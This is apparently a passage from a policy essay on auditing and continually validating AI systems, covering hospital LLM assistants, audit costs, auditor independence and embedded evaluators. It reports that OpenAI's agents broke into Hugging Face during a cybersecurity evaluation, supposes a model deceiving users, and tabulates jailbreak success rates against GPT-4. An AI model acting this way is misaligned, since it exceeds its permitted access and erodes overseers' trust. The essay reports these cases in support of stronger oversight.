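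Even the published audits may be hard to compare from one year to the next. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules leave much to the auditor, including how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The law also lets an audit exclude certain historical data, such as particular periods, if the report discloses this. A better ratio in the second year could therefore come from a fairer tool or from a different choice of data. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) identify further difficulties with metrics, data reliability and the inclusion of demographic groups. They work for Eticas.ai, which has built software to help employers comply.

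The scheme worked badly because employers could decide that it did not apply to them, and the city seldom noticed when they were wrong. None of this suggests that a year is the wrong interval. Illinois has made coverage easier to check by basing it on revenue and computing power, which are easier to verify than a tool's role in a hiring decision. The state will also publish a list of the large developers that have filed a disclosure statement, and there will be few enough large developers for officials to know them all. Illinois could still repeat the city's mistake if its officials checked only that each report existed, not what it contained.

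### How long does a yearly finding stay true?

A developer may have replaced a system by the time anyone reads the audit report on it. GPT-4o received five major updates in about a year, so an average version lasted around ten weeks. If an auditor had tested one version and taken three months to write the report, customers would probably have been using another version by publication.

A long interval between audits also delays the discovery of new flaws. If flaws arise at random times and only the audit can find them, a yearly audit will find them after six months on average, and a quarterly one after about six weeks. These figures assume that the audit never misses a flaw, so the real delays would be longer.

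Supporters can accept this as a reason not to rely on yearly tests of behaviour and still defend yearly audits of companies. Suppose an auditor finds that a developer released three of its eight versions in 2028 without the safety approval that its framework requires. All eight might be out of service by the end of 2029, but the finding would still be a reason to doubt the approval of the ninth. On this view, Illinois's decision to audit compliance instead of models is an advantage, because the results should stay useful for longer.

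The reply is plausible, but it rests on reasoning, not on measurements of how long governance findings last. AI companies can also reorganise quickly. OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling highly capable AI in July 2023 and dissolved it in May 2024, so a favourable audit of that team in autumn 2023 would have been out of date by the following summer. SB 315 offers some protection, because a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. But a company could leave the framework unchanged and move half of its safety staff to other work, and the auditor might not find out until the following year.

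The hospital could use the developer's Illinois report when choosing a supplier, but would still need its own tests to find out whether last week's update had made the assistant worse.

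## The case for continual validation

Supporters of continual validation would have the hospital run such tests for as long as it uses the assistant. Their argument comes largely from medicine. Doctors used statistical models to estimate patients' risks long before language models existed, and researchers found that the statistical models could become inaccurate even when nobody had changed them.

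### Why no prediction model is ever simply "validated"

A clinical prediction model estimates a patient's risk from facts such as age and test results. Its developers first test it on patients like those they used to build it. They or others may then test it on new patients from another place or a later period, which statisticians call external validation. Researchers often treat a model that passes as validated for good. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that this is never justified, for three reasons.

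Patients differ from place to place. One study tested models for diagnosing ovarian cancer at 17 centres in seven countries. At specialist cancer centres, 26% of patients had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere. Every model was better at distinguishing malignant from benign tumours at the specialist centres.

A model's score can also change with the patients and scanners used to test it. A model that detected hip fractures on X-rays had a c-statistic of 0.78, meaning it had a 78% chance of giving a random patient with a fracture a higher risk than a random patient without one. Guessing would score 0.5. When researchers compared fractured and healthy hips from similar patients, X-rayed on similar scanners, the score fell to 0.52. The model seems to have relied heavily on clues such as the patient's age and the type of scanner.

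Patients and measurements also change over time. The EuroSCORE model predicts whether patients will die in hospital after heart surgery. A study of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011 compared its predictions with what happened. At first the average predicted risk was 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By the end the average prediction had risen to 7.6% while deaths had fallen to 2.8%, so EuroSCORE overstated the risk by a factor of 2.7 instead of 1.4. Patients had become older and more of them had recently had a heart attack, but anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare had improved.

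EuroSCORE still ranked patients about as well as before, with a c-statistic that stayed between 0.79 and 0.85. A hospital that checked only the ranking would not have noticed that the predicted risks a surgeon might quote to patients were badly wrong.

A rule requiring new tests only after a declared change to the software would have missed this problem, which weakens the case for one-time validation. Supporters of one-time validation could count better surgery as a material change, but surgery improved gradually and nobody was responsible for declaring the change.

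A successful model can make its own predictions wrong. If it predicts that a patient will die, and doctors act on the warning and save the patient, the model appears to have overestimated the risk.

### Recurring local validation

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *All models are local*, propose replacing the single external validation with repeated tests at each hospital for as long as it uses the model. Their main example is a model from the records company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported c-statistics of 0.73 to 0.83, based on three health systems, but later studies found 0.60 to 0.64. Epic then announced that it would adapt the next version to each hospital's patients.

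Under the proposal, a hospital would proceed roughly as follows:

1. Staff run the model on the hospital's own past patients.
2. They run it in "silent mode" on current patients. The software records its predictions without showing them to clinicians, and staff later compare them with what happened.
3. Engineers fine-tune the model on the data from the silent period. Even a small amount can help.
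4. Clinicians start using the model, and staff repeat the tests regularly.
5. If performance declines, engineers retrain or otherwise update the model.

The tests should cover more than accuracy. A shorter version by Youssef and colleagues, *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, adds cost-effectiveness, disruption to clinicians' work and fairness between groups of patients. None of these can be measured remotely, because two teams may respond differently to the same warning.

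Youssef and colleagues do not say how often a hospital should retest a model or at what score it should stop using it. They also do not compare hospitals that retest with hospitals that don't. The sepsis model shows that a good result elsewhere may not hold locally, which supports testing at each site before use, while EuroSCORE is better evidence for testing again later.

### What carries over to language models

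Part of the medical argument does not apply to language models. A sepsis model learns from a particular group of patients, so its performance tends to decline as patients become less like that group. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, point out that a general language model never learned one task from one hospital's patients, so it has no original group for new patients to differ from. They conclude that we cannot assume this decline will inevitably occur. They still expect the model's behavior to vary between patients in ways that are hard to predict.

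The case for local testing therefore still holds, and silent mode suits the hospital's assistant. For two weeks, the assistant could draft replies hidden from the nurses while they wrote their own. Clinicians could then compare the two sets. This would take more work than checking a sepsis model, because few messages have a single correct reply.

The remedy also has to change, because a hospital that reaches a model through an API usually can't retrain it whenever it likes. Kellogg and colleagues suggest first trying a better prompt, better tools or a better database for the model to search. If the problem is how people use the product, the hospital may need to train its staff or redesign the screen.

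The developer's updates are another reason to retest, one that did not apply to EuroSCORE. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a study of fairness audits, concludes that because of such updates a deployer cannot rely on certifying its system once. Besides pinning, it recommends that deployers treat a retirement notice as a reason for a new audit and record the version of the test itself. If the hospital used a second language model to grade the drafts, for example, an update to the grader could look like a change in the assistant.

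### Monitoring capabilities instead of tasks

Testing every use of a language model separately soon becomes hard to manage. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analyses survey answers from 2,203 hospitals and finds that 77% used generative AI in 2025. Hospitals that used any AI reported an average of 9.4 uses from a list of 16 that included older predictive tools. Staff also invent new uses for a general model by typing a new request.

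Kellogg and colleagues argue that, cost aside, separate monitoring can miss a weakness that several tasks share. They imagine a hospital that uses one model to summarise hospital stays, write up consultations and produce discharge instructions. Reviewers of each task see only an occasional missing fact. Someone who combines the reports can see that the model omits facts whenever the input exceeds a certain length, and engineers can then fix all three tasks by shortening the input.

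Combining results across tasks makes it easier to distinguish a real change from chance. Suppose reviewers check 100 outputs a month for each of three tasks and normally find two per task with a missing fact. If they find four in one task, that may be chance, since four or more would occur by chance about one month in seven. If they find four in all three tasks, the total is twelve instead of six, and twelve or more would occur by chance only about one month in fifty.

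Kellogg and colleagues therefore want hospitals to organise monitoring around capabilities, the general functions that many tasks share. These include summarising, extracting facts, classifying, simplifying, translating, clinical reasoning and finding documents, as well as safeguards such as refusing unsafe requests. For nearly all of these, a hospital would track factual accuracy, stability when the wording changes, differences between groups of patients, and how heavily staff edit the output. It would also track readability for text that patients read, and soundness of reasoning for clinical advice.

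Checking all this by hand would be impossible, so they propose two tiers. Automatic measures and a second language model acting as a judge would screen outputs frequently, and people would review any flagged outputs. People would also have to check the judge from time to time.

One drawback of pooling is that a combined score could hide failures in particular groups. A model might simplify text well on average but fail with messages from pregnant patients. Kellogg and colleagues accept that the riskiest uses need their own monitoring, and that one fix may not work for every task. In the published version, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2026) add that the whole system may be too expensive for some hospitals, and suggest that small ones could check a simple sample by hand. So far they have proposed a design but reported no results.

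Stanford's hospitals already do something similar. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, which gives language models access to patients' records. Some of its uses are fixed tasks, such as finding patients who could move to a less specialised ward. For each new task, staff build a test set with answers that clinicians have checked, and rerun it whenever the developer updates or retires the model. They also periodically retrieve some of the test patients' records again to check whether the data reaching the model has changed.

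ChatEHR also has an open chat window, where nobody knows in advance what clinicians will ask. Only ten of the twenty most common medical tasks there matched a task in the medical benchmarks that had helped Stanford choose its models. Shah and colleagues therefore sort the logs by task and measure errors in the common tasks. Summarization was the most common. In a 10% sample of conversations from September to December 2025, 719 summaries contained an average of 2.33 claims each that the patient's record did not support. User feedback would have been a poor substitute for these measurements, since only about 5% of users gave any.

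The same method had found 2.49 unsupported claims per summary during the July pilot, close to the later figure, which is a fair point in favor of one-time validation. But Stanford had expanded access in the meantime from 150 clinicians to about 7,000, and could not have known that the figure would hold without measuring it again.

### Matching the frequency to the rate of change

Brundage and colleagues would not check everything continuously. They sort the things an auditor examines by how fast they change:

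| Rate of change | Examples | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Governance, safety culture, incident procedures, security | A thorough review once or twice a year |
| In steps | Training runs, releases, later fine-tuning, serious incidents | A review when the event happens |
| Fast | API behaviour, settings, drift, how people use the product | Automated monitoring that logs changes and raises alerts |

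Speed matters, but a check may also need to be more frequent if a failure would be very harmful, the evidence is uncertain, or readers want a higher level of assurance.

This scheme includes much of what the rival views recommend. Its first row is a scheduled audit, and its second resembles the rule of retesting after a declared change. The disagreement is over the third row, and over whether anyone should keep checking when no audit is due and no change has been declared.

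Brundage and colleagues also want each audit certificate to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers reach the model. If a condition fails, the certificate is no longer fully valid until an auditor has reviewed the change. A certificate can also have an expiry date. They note that information security and aviation already work on similar principles, although AI products may change far more often than aircraft do. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents in finance, with a validity period and a machine-readable list of voiding changes.

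With such a system, readers can tell whether a certificate still applies, whereas an ordinary PDF report stays the same after a major update to the model.

### One year with the hospital assistant

The hospital's certificate might state that the assistant is fit to draft replies to adult primary care patients if it uses a pinned model version and the current prompt, filters and retrieval software, and if a nurse approves each reply. It would also set a limit of three seriously wrong drafts in any monthly sample of 100.

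Software would check the versions and settings every day and count nurses' corrections. From February onwards, clinicians would judge the monthly sample. The rest of the year might look like this:

| Month | What happens | What the hospital does | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | The assistant finishes two weeks in silent mode | Clinicians judge 500 drafts | Begins |
| March | An engineer wants to shorten replies by changing the prompt | Clinicians judge drafts for 200 old messages before the change goes live | Continues, with the new prompt listed |
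| May | Clinics adopt a new template for their notes and tell nobody | A weekly check finds that part of each note no longer reaches the model; engineers repair the software and clinicians judge 100 drafts | Suspended during the repair |
| June | The first governance review falls due | A reviewer asks who answers alerts, whether nurses still read the drafts, and whether the developer has announced its changes | Continues |
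| August | The developer announces that it will retire the pinned version in October | Clinicians judge 500 drafts from the successor in silent mode | Covers the old version until the switch, then the new one |
| November | A maternity clinic joins the portal | Nurses answer its messages themselves while clinicians judge 250 silent drafts | Excludes maternity until the drafts pass |
| December | The second governance review falls due | The reviewer also compares the year's results with January's | Expires in January unless renewed |

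A careful hospital that retested after declared changes would also have dealt with the events of March, August and November. Only the weekly check caught the May template change. A yearly test would not have caught it until January, after the assistant had worked from incomplete notes for about eight months.

At 25 drafts an hour, clinicians would need 106 hours to judge all these drafts, including 44 for the monthly samples. A single yearly test of 500 drafts would take 20 hours. The hospital would also have to pay for the reviewer, the engineers and the monitoring software.

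Developers would have to do some of the continual validation. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) divides the work so that developers track drift and stability while hospitals check that the product is safe in their own workflow. According to the paper, waiting for complaints is unlikely to be enough.

Many hospitals are far from this standard, even with older and simpler models. According to *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, 58.1% of hospitals using such models in 2024 evaluated and monitored them after introducing them. In *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, a senior hospital official recalled that about five years earlier, nobody had monitored anything. Colleagues' first rule was to "just check it once a year at least for right now".

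An alert is also useless if nobody has to act on it. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes Stanford's approach, which is to write a plan for each system that states what to measure, when to review it, who must respond and what that person should do.

### Nobody agrees on what counts as a material change

Certificates that lapse after a material change seem to need a definition of "material change". Brundage and colleagues admit that AI auditors, unlike financial auditors, have no agreed threshold for materiality. Continual validation could therefore face the same difficulty as one-time validation.

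*Silent Updates* (2026) proposes to replace the phrase "material change" with three triggers, each with its own consequence:

- Capability: if test scores move past a set threshold, refusals change significantly or a new dangerous ability appears, the developer must evaluate the model again in full.
- Drift: if answers to a large fixed set of prompts shift by more than a set amount, the developer must update its documentation.
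- Component: if anyone changes a prompt, filter, tool or source of documents, the developer must log and disclose the change within a set time.

The component trigger doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of how important a change is, so a company could not avoid it by calling a change minor. Someone still has to choose the numbers for the other two triggers.

A hospital can also assess each piece of evidence separately instead of giving a single verdict on the whole system. In *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, each piece of evidence comes with a list of the components it depends on. When a component changes, the response may be a note in the record, a review by a person or a new test, depending on how much the evidence relies on that component and how large the change is. If the hospital has shown that the portal will not send a reply without a nurse's approval, that result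 still holds when the language model is replaced, but clinicians would need to judge the new model's drafts.

Researchers also differ over what to assume when the effect of a change is unclear. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) favours the rule in DO-330, an aviation standard for software tools, that earlier approval lapses unless the applicant shows it still holds. Brundage and colleagues warn auditors against overreacting to changes. The aviation rule makes sense for a system that could kill someone without warning, but a hospital that applied it to every edited prompt might stop making improvements.

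Continual validation depends less than one-time validation on how "material change" is defined. If the hospital retests only after material changes and wrongly dismisses an update as minor, nothing in that rule will correct the mistake. If it checks a sample of 100 drafts every month, it has another chance to notice within weeks, provided the effect is large enough to show up in the sample.

### Can a standard under constant review give a verdict?

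If validation never ends, the hospital's directors may wonder what they are supposed to approve. They have to decide whether patients will receive these replies on Monday, and knowing that checks are still under way doesn't settle that decision.

Van Calster and colleagues accept that some evidence is stronger than other evidence. If a model had performed well, with little variation, in recent tests at dozens of varied locations, they would find this important and reassuring, though it would not guarantee good performance at a new hospital or in the future. They object to a permanent label, and a directors' decision does not need to be permanent.

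A verdict can also be narrow. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) labels a claim supported, defeated or unresolved. The hospital might find the assistant's fitness supported for adult primary care messages in English but unresolved for those in Spanish, and let it draft only the English ones. The paper adds that models sometimes change too fast for a proposed use to be practical. In that case the directors should refuse permission, which is also a clear verdict.

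Frequent testing does create false alarms. If the rate of seriously wrong drafts stays at one in 100, a monthly sample of 100 will exceed the limit of three about 2% of the time. Over eleven months, the hospital would have nearly a one in five chance of at least one false alarm. It can respond to a first alarm by judging several hundred more drafts, and suspend the certificate only if those are also bad.

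A more serious danger is that the hospital might gradually relax its standard, since somebody still has to decide which monitoring results are acceptable. Stanford's leaders approved the wider release of ChatEHR after seeing the pilot's results, including the 2.49 unsupported claims per summary. If a later sample showed 3.5, they would be under pressure to accept that too, because clinicians would have come to depend on the tool. A hospital can resist this by setting the limit before launch, as manufacturers do in the FDA's change plans, and requiring a written reason for changing it.

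The hospital must also be able to act if the model fails validation. Kellogg and colleagues warn that clinicians may lose skills they no longer practise, which would make a failing model hard to switch off. They recommend that staff regularly do important tasks without AI. The hospital could, for example, have nurses answer every message themselves one day a month.

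## The case that more auditing may not buy more safety

The hospital's year of continual validation would take 106 hours of clinicians' time. At five minutes a message, they could have answered more than 1,200 patients themselves in that time, and a sceptic would ask which use of it prevents more harm. Even if audits do find problems, the sceptic's case holds if the next audit isn't worth the resources it takes, or if people become less careful once they hear that somebody has done one.

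### What an audit costs

Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that an audit at AAL-1, the lowest of their assurance levels, would cost $300,000 to $600,000. An audit at AAL-2 might cost about $1 million or more, and one at AAL-3 or AAL-4 several million dollars a year. A developer with six major releases a year would therefore pay $1.8 million to $3.6 million to audit each one at AAL-1, or about $6 million or more at AAL-2. The AAL-1 total would be 0.4% to 0.7% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the threshold for Illinois's yearly audit, and 9% to 18% for a start-up with $20 million in revenue.

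Some of the coauthors have a commercial interest in the subject. They work for UL Solutions, which sells testing and certification, and for the AI Underwriting Company, a specialist insurer that wants its customers to have audits.

Salaries probably account for much of the price. According to Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, AVERI, the think tank that Miles Brundage founded to promote such audits, was seeking $13 million to employ 14 people for two years. That is about $460,000 per person per year, including overheads. AVERI does not conduct audits itself, but at that rate the price of an AAL-1 audit would pay for eight to fifteen months of one person's work.

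The computing can be much cheaper. In 2025 the Princeton-led Holistic Agent Leaderboard ran nine models through nine tests of AI agents for about $40,000, or less than $2 for each of its 21,730 runs. Longer tasks cost more, and at $50 a run the same number would cost about $1.1 million. Brundage and colleagues expect automation to make audits cheaper, but auditors may need more computing power as the stakes rise, which could cancel the saving.

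These are prices for auditing developers, and a deployer's own checks cost far less. But a small deployer can't shrink its checks in proportion to its size. If the hospital receives 9,000 messages a month and judges 100 drafts, it checks about 1% of the total. A clinic with 300 messages a month would have to judge about 75 drafts, a quarter of its total, to estimate its error rate as precisely.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that an assurance process too expensive for smaller firms would leave gaps across the market. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance. Lawmakers in California and New York tried to spare smaller companies by applying some rules only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, but start-ups dispute that this frees them from the burden, according to Lawfare. One possible reason is that a large customer can demand an audit even where the law does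 not.

### Few people can do the work

More funding cannot quickly increase the number of auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimated that at the end of 2025 only a few hundred people worked full time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. They put METR's staff at about 21 to 50 and Apollo Research's at 15 to 20. Apollo has since assigned six people to one four-month project, described in its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Six people would have been 30% to 40% of its earlier staff.

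Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because it cannot examine a role that none of its members understands. People with these skills often receive lucrative offers from the companies they would be auditing. Kahn reports that Brundage's answer is to build teams from several sources, such as an accounting firm, a cybersecurity firm, a safety nonprofit and a university.

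If a law increased demand for audits faster than training increased the supply of auditors, some firms would probably respond with quick, shallow audits. Brundage and colleagues recognise this danger. They think auditors could cover most frontier developers at the lower levels, but could not immediately meet demand if every developer wanted the highest level.

Auditors may also avoid the systems that most need examination. A small firm that earns $500,000 from an audit could be sued for far more if a developer blamed the audit report for a fall in its share price. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, as long as someone remains liable for any harm.

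### When the company pays its own auditor

Under the "auditee pays" model, a company chooses and pays its own auditor. Even if the fee does not depend on the result, the auditor may fear losing the next contract if its report is harsh. Brundage and colleagues warn that competition for contracts can turn audits into rubber-stamping, as they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis.

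One common safeguard is to limit how much of an auditor's income comes from a single client, typically to 10% or 15%. This would be hard to apply to frontier AI. An auditor needs at least seven clients of equal size to stay below 15%, and only six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors. If one firm worked for all six and nobody else, it would receive an average of 17% of its income from each, so it would need either other work or a higher limit.

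Brundage and colleagues also propose a body to oversee AI auditors. It would resemble the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere to supervise the auditors of listed companies. The AI body would set standards, accredit auditors, and fine them or withdraw their accreditation after serious failures. It could also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, to check whether the conclusions match. Many of its board members would come from outside both AI and auditing, to limit either industry's influence.

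Cooling-off periods make people wait before they move between an auditor and a company it audits. Long waits could exclude much of the small pool of experts, so Brundage and colleagues would let a developer's recent employees do narrow technical work on an audit but not lead it.

Another remedy is to fund audits differently, through an insurer, a fund run by a regulator, the developer's business customers or an industry-wide levy. Insurers have good reason to want accurate audits, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Brundage and colleagues do not yet recommend any of these, because there is little evidence about how well they work.

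Some of the best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent other people to recheck some readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories reduced their pollution.

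The experiment supports the sceptics' complaint about ordinary paid audits, but suggests that better rules can fix much of the problem. Its lessons may not transfer fully to AI, because a smoke measurement is easier to repeat than a judgement about whether a developer's safety case is sound, and because random assignment requires a larger supply of auditors.

Auditors can depend on a company even if it pays them nothing. METR took no payment for its autumn engagement at Anthropic, and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is taking none for a pilot at OpenAI. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI will still provide the computing power, equipment and workspace. Both nonprofits also need the developer's permission to come back.

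### Outside evaluators with desks inside the company

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for compulsory testing by qualified third parties. The Decoder reports that he wanted a government agency to be able to block or withdraw dangerous models, and used aircraft inspection as his example. On 12 September he proposed that frontier developers, without waiting for a law, each give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trained them. This would also help verify any promise to slow down development.

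Chiodo called Amodei's view "extremely naive". He told Krywko that evaluators would get a badge and a desk, join the staff for drinks on Fridays, and find it hard to criticise people who had almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, a law professor who also directs a consulting firm, called this process cultural capture.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No". METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that comparable ties would probably disqualify a financial auditor, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has given METR.

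The last objection is the most serious because a company that withdraws access can prevent the next report altogether, while friendship might soften it. Amodei compared his proposal to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to

Besides METR, Anthropic is using SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the developer they evaluate or depend on it financially. An evaluator that owns no shares can still have other business ties to the developer, and Accenture had announced a commercial partnership with Anthropic in December 2025.

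Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise of employee-like access in September. On 16 November the company named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice but thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

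The published terms of three of the arrangements differ:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Like an employee's | Selected models, training data and test results; staff whom OpenAI has approved | A handful of models, including at least one for internal use only; selected tests and records |
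| Limits on publication | Anthropic may remove confidential information, but not a finding because it is unfavourable | The same principle applies; claims from talks with staff also need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | OpenAI may request the removal of non-public information; no results about internal-only models |
| What the evaluators may disclose | Whether redactions affected their findings | The limits of their work, including any refusal to confirm a claim | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how restrictions affected their conclusions |

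OpenAI's terms fall short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, points out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

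The ban on publishing results about internal-only models may matter more than the missing Slack access. If Transluce found that an unreleased model deceived its users inside OpenAI, it could not tell the public, only the company and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report.

The OpenAI pilots have not yet produced their reports, so METR's work at Anthropic is better evidence of what evaluators can do in practice. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic has no veto over what METR publishes. METR has already publicly disagreed with Anthropic over the early warning threshold, which a fully captured evaluator probably would not have done.

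Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That aim is reasonable but also commercial, and readers cannot check whether each redaction served it. Edwards had predicted that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Anthropic and METR still agreed that the risk was low, so the arrangement will face a harder test when an evaluator's finding would delay a valuable release.

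### A certificate can reassure too much

Suppose ten of every 100 models have a serious flaw. Auditors find six of the flaws, the developers repair them, and all 100 models receive certificates. Four flawed models remain, so auditing has removed 60% of the danger. But if customers then trust certified models with three times as much sensitive work, the four flawed models will do as much harm as twelve would have done before. If the auditors find only two of the ten flaws, a 25% increase in use cancels the benefit.

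The extra use may be worth the extra harm, because customers also benefit from the use. The extra use becomes a problem when customers would have relied on the models less if they had known what the audit left out. How strongly customers of AI companies respond to certificates is an open question.

Financial auditors have long struggled with what Brundage and colleagues call an "expectations gap", in which the public thinks an audit guarantees that there is no fraud, while auditors promise much less. Stated assurance levels could narrow the gap, but only for readers who know what an audit at each level can detect. The White House accord of 29 September leaves room for confusion because, as Desai points out, it calls for independent assessment without defining who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire a firm to judge controls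 the same firm had helped design, and still claim to have met the commitment.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed assessment scheme could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". It cites New York City's hiring law as a scheme too narrow to change much of what employers do.

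A company could use an audit in court to show that it had taken reasonable care, which Brundage and colleagues see as an advantage. That is fair if the audit was thorough, but if it was shallow, an injured patient might lose a case against a hospital because the hospital had relied on a certificate that meant little. Some policy proposals go further and would limit the legal liability of developers who submit to audits. Brundage and colleagues warn that giving developers broad protection from liability in return for shallow audits by unqualified people would leave almost everyone worse off.

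### What the defenders reply

If nobody outside a company examines its private evidence, the public has to rely on the company's own account. Brundage told Kahn he learned while working at OpenAI that AI companies "kind of write their own rules". Without METR's review, the public would have had only Anthropic's judgement about its warning threshold.

Government testers could replace private auditors, but most governments find it hard to hire enough specialists and keep up with new models. Even so, according to Brundage and colleagues, the British and American testing institutes found safety problems before release, and developers then fixed them. This is direct evidence that outside testing can improve a product, though it does not show how many problems the institutes missed or whether the developers would later have found the same problems themselves.

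Defenders also argue that many past failures are a reason for deeper audits. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Evaluators inside the company would at least have had a chance to notice it, though nobody can show that they would have. Apollo conducts embedded evaluations, so it has an interest in the argument. It also concedes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that these evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

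Auditing has a mixed record in other industries. Auditors failed to prevent the frauds at Enron and the German payments company Wirecard, and conflicts of interest have persisted through several reforms. Still, American lawmakers responded to Enron by supervising auditors more closely, not by abandoning audits. Aviation has a strong safety record, but it combines outside approval of designs with compulsory incident reports and, in some cases, criminal liability. Regulators let Boeing certify too much of its own work, which led to two fatal crashes of the 737 MAX. The United States made approval of drugs before sale compulsory only after elixir sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937.

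These histories don't let us separate the effect of audits from the effects of better technology and tougher laws. The Gujarat experiment avoids this problem because the researchers changed only how the auditors were chosen, paid and checked. It suggests that a developer might get more safety from its next million dollars by paying into a common fund for independently assigned auditors than by paying a firm of its choice for another audit.

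Better payment rules would not answer the objection about cost. The developer with six releases a year could save $1.2 million to $2.4 million if only two of them differed enough from the previous version to need a new AAL-1 audit.

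## Do released models change enough to void an earlier result?

A developer can safely skip auditing a new release only if it behaves much like the previous one. Researchers have measured changes in hosted models since 2023, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published their own accounts of changes that went wrong. In some cases the developer replaced one version with another, and in others a version's answers changed although its name and weights stayed the same. Pinning a version protects the hospital from replacements but not from a fault in the servers that run that version.

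### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, put the same questions to two dated versions of GPT-4 and two of GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. In one task, the models had to decide whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and half of them were. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, about as good as a coin toss, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's other results moved in both directions:

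| Task for GPT-4 | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Counting "happy numbers", a puzzle about the squares of digits: correct | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Opinion survey: questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Questions it should refuse: answered directly | 21% | 5% |
| The same questions with a popular jailbreak: answered directly | 78% | 31% |
| US medical licensing exam: correct | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Programming problems: code that ran as supplied and passed | 52% | 10% |
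| Questions that need several Wikipedia searches: exact answer | 1.2% | 37.8% |

Chance cannot explain differences of this size. When the researchers gave the opinion survey twice to the same version of GPT-3.5, 2.8% of the answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the March and June versions, 27% differed.

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected to a paper's prime-number result. The first version of the paper tested only primes, so a model that always answered "prime" would score 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers with no factor below 30. The March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime and the June version called almost every number composite, so neither was really checking for factors. They concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but its capability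 had not. In their view, a model's capabilities come from pre-training, and developers' repeated fine-tuning affects whether the model shows them in response to a given prompt.

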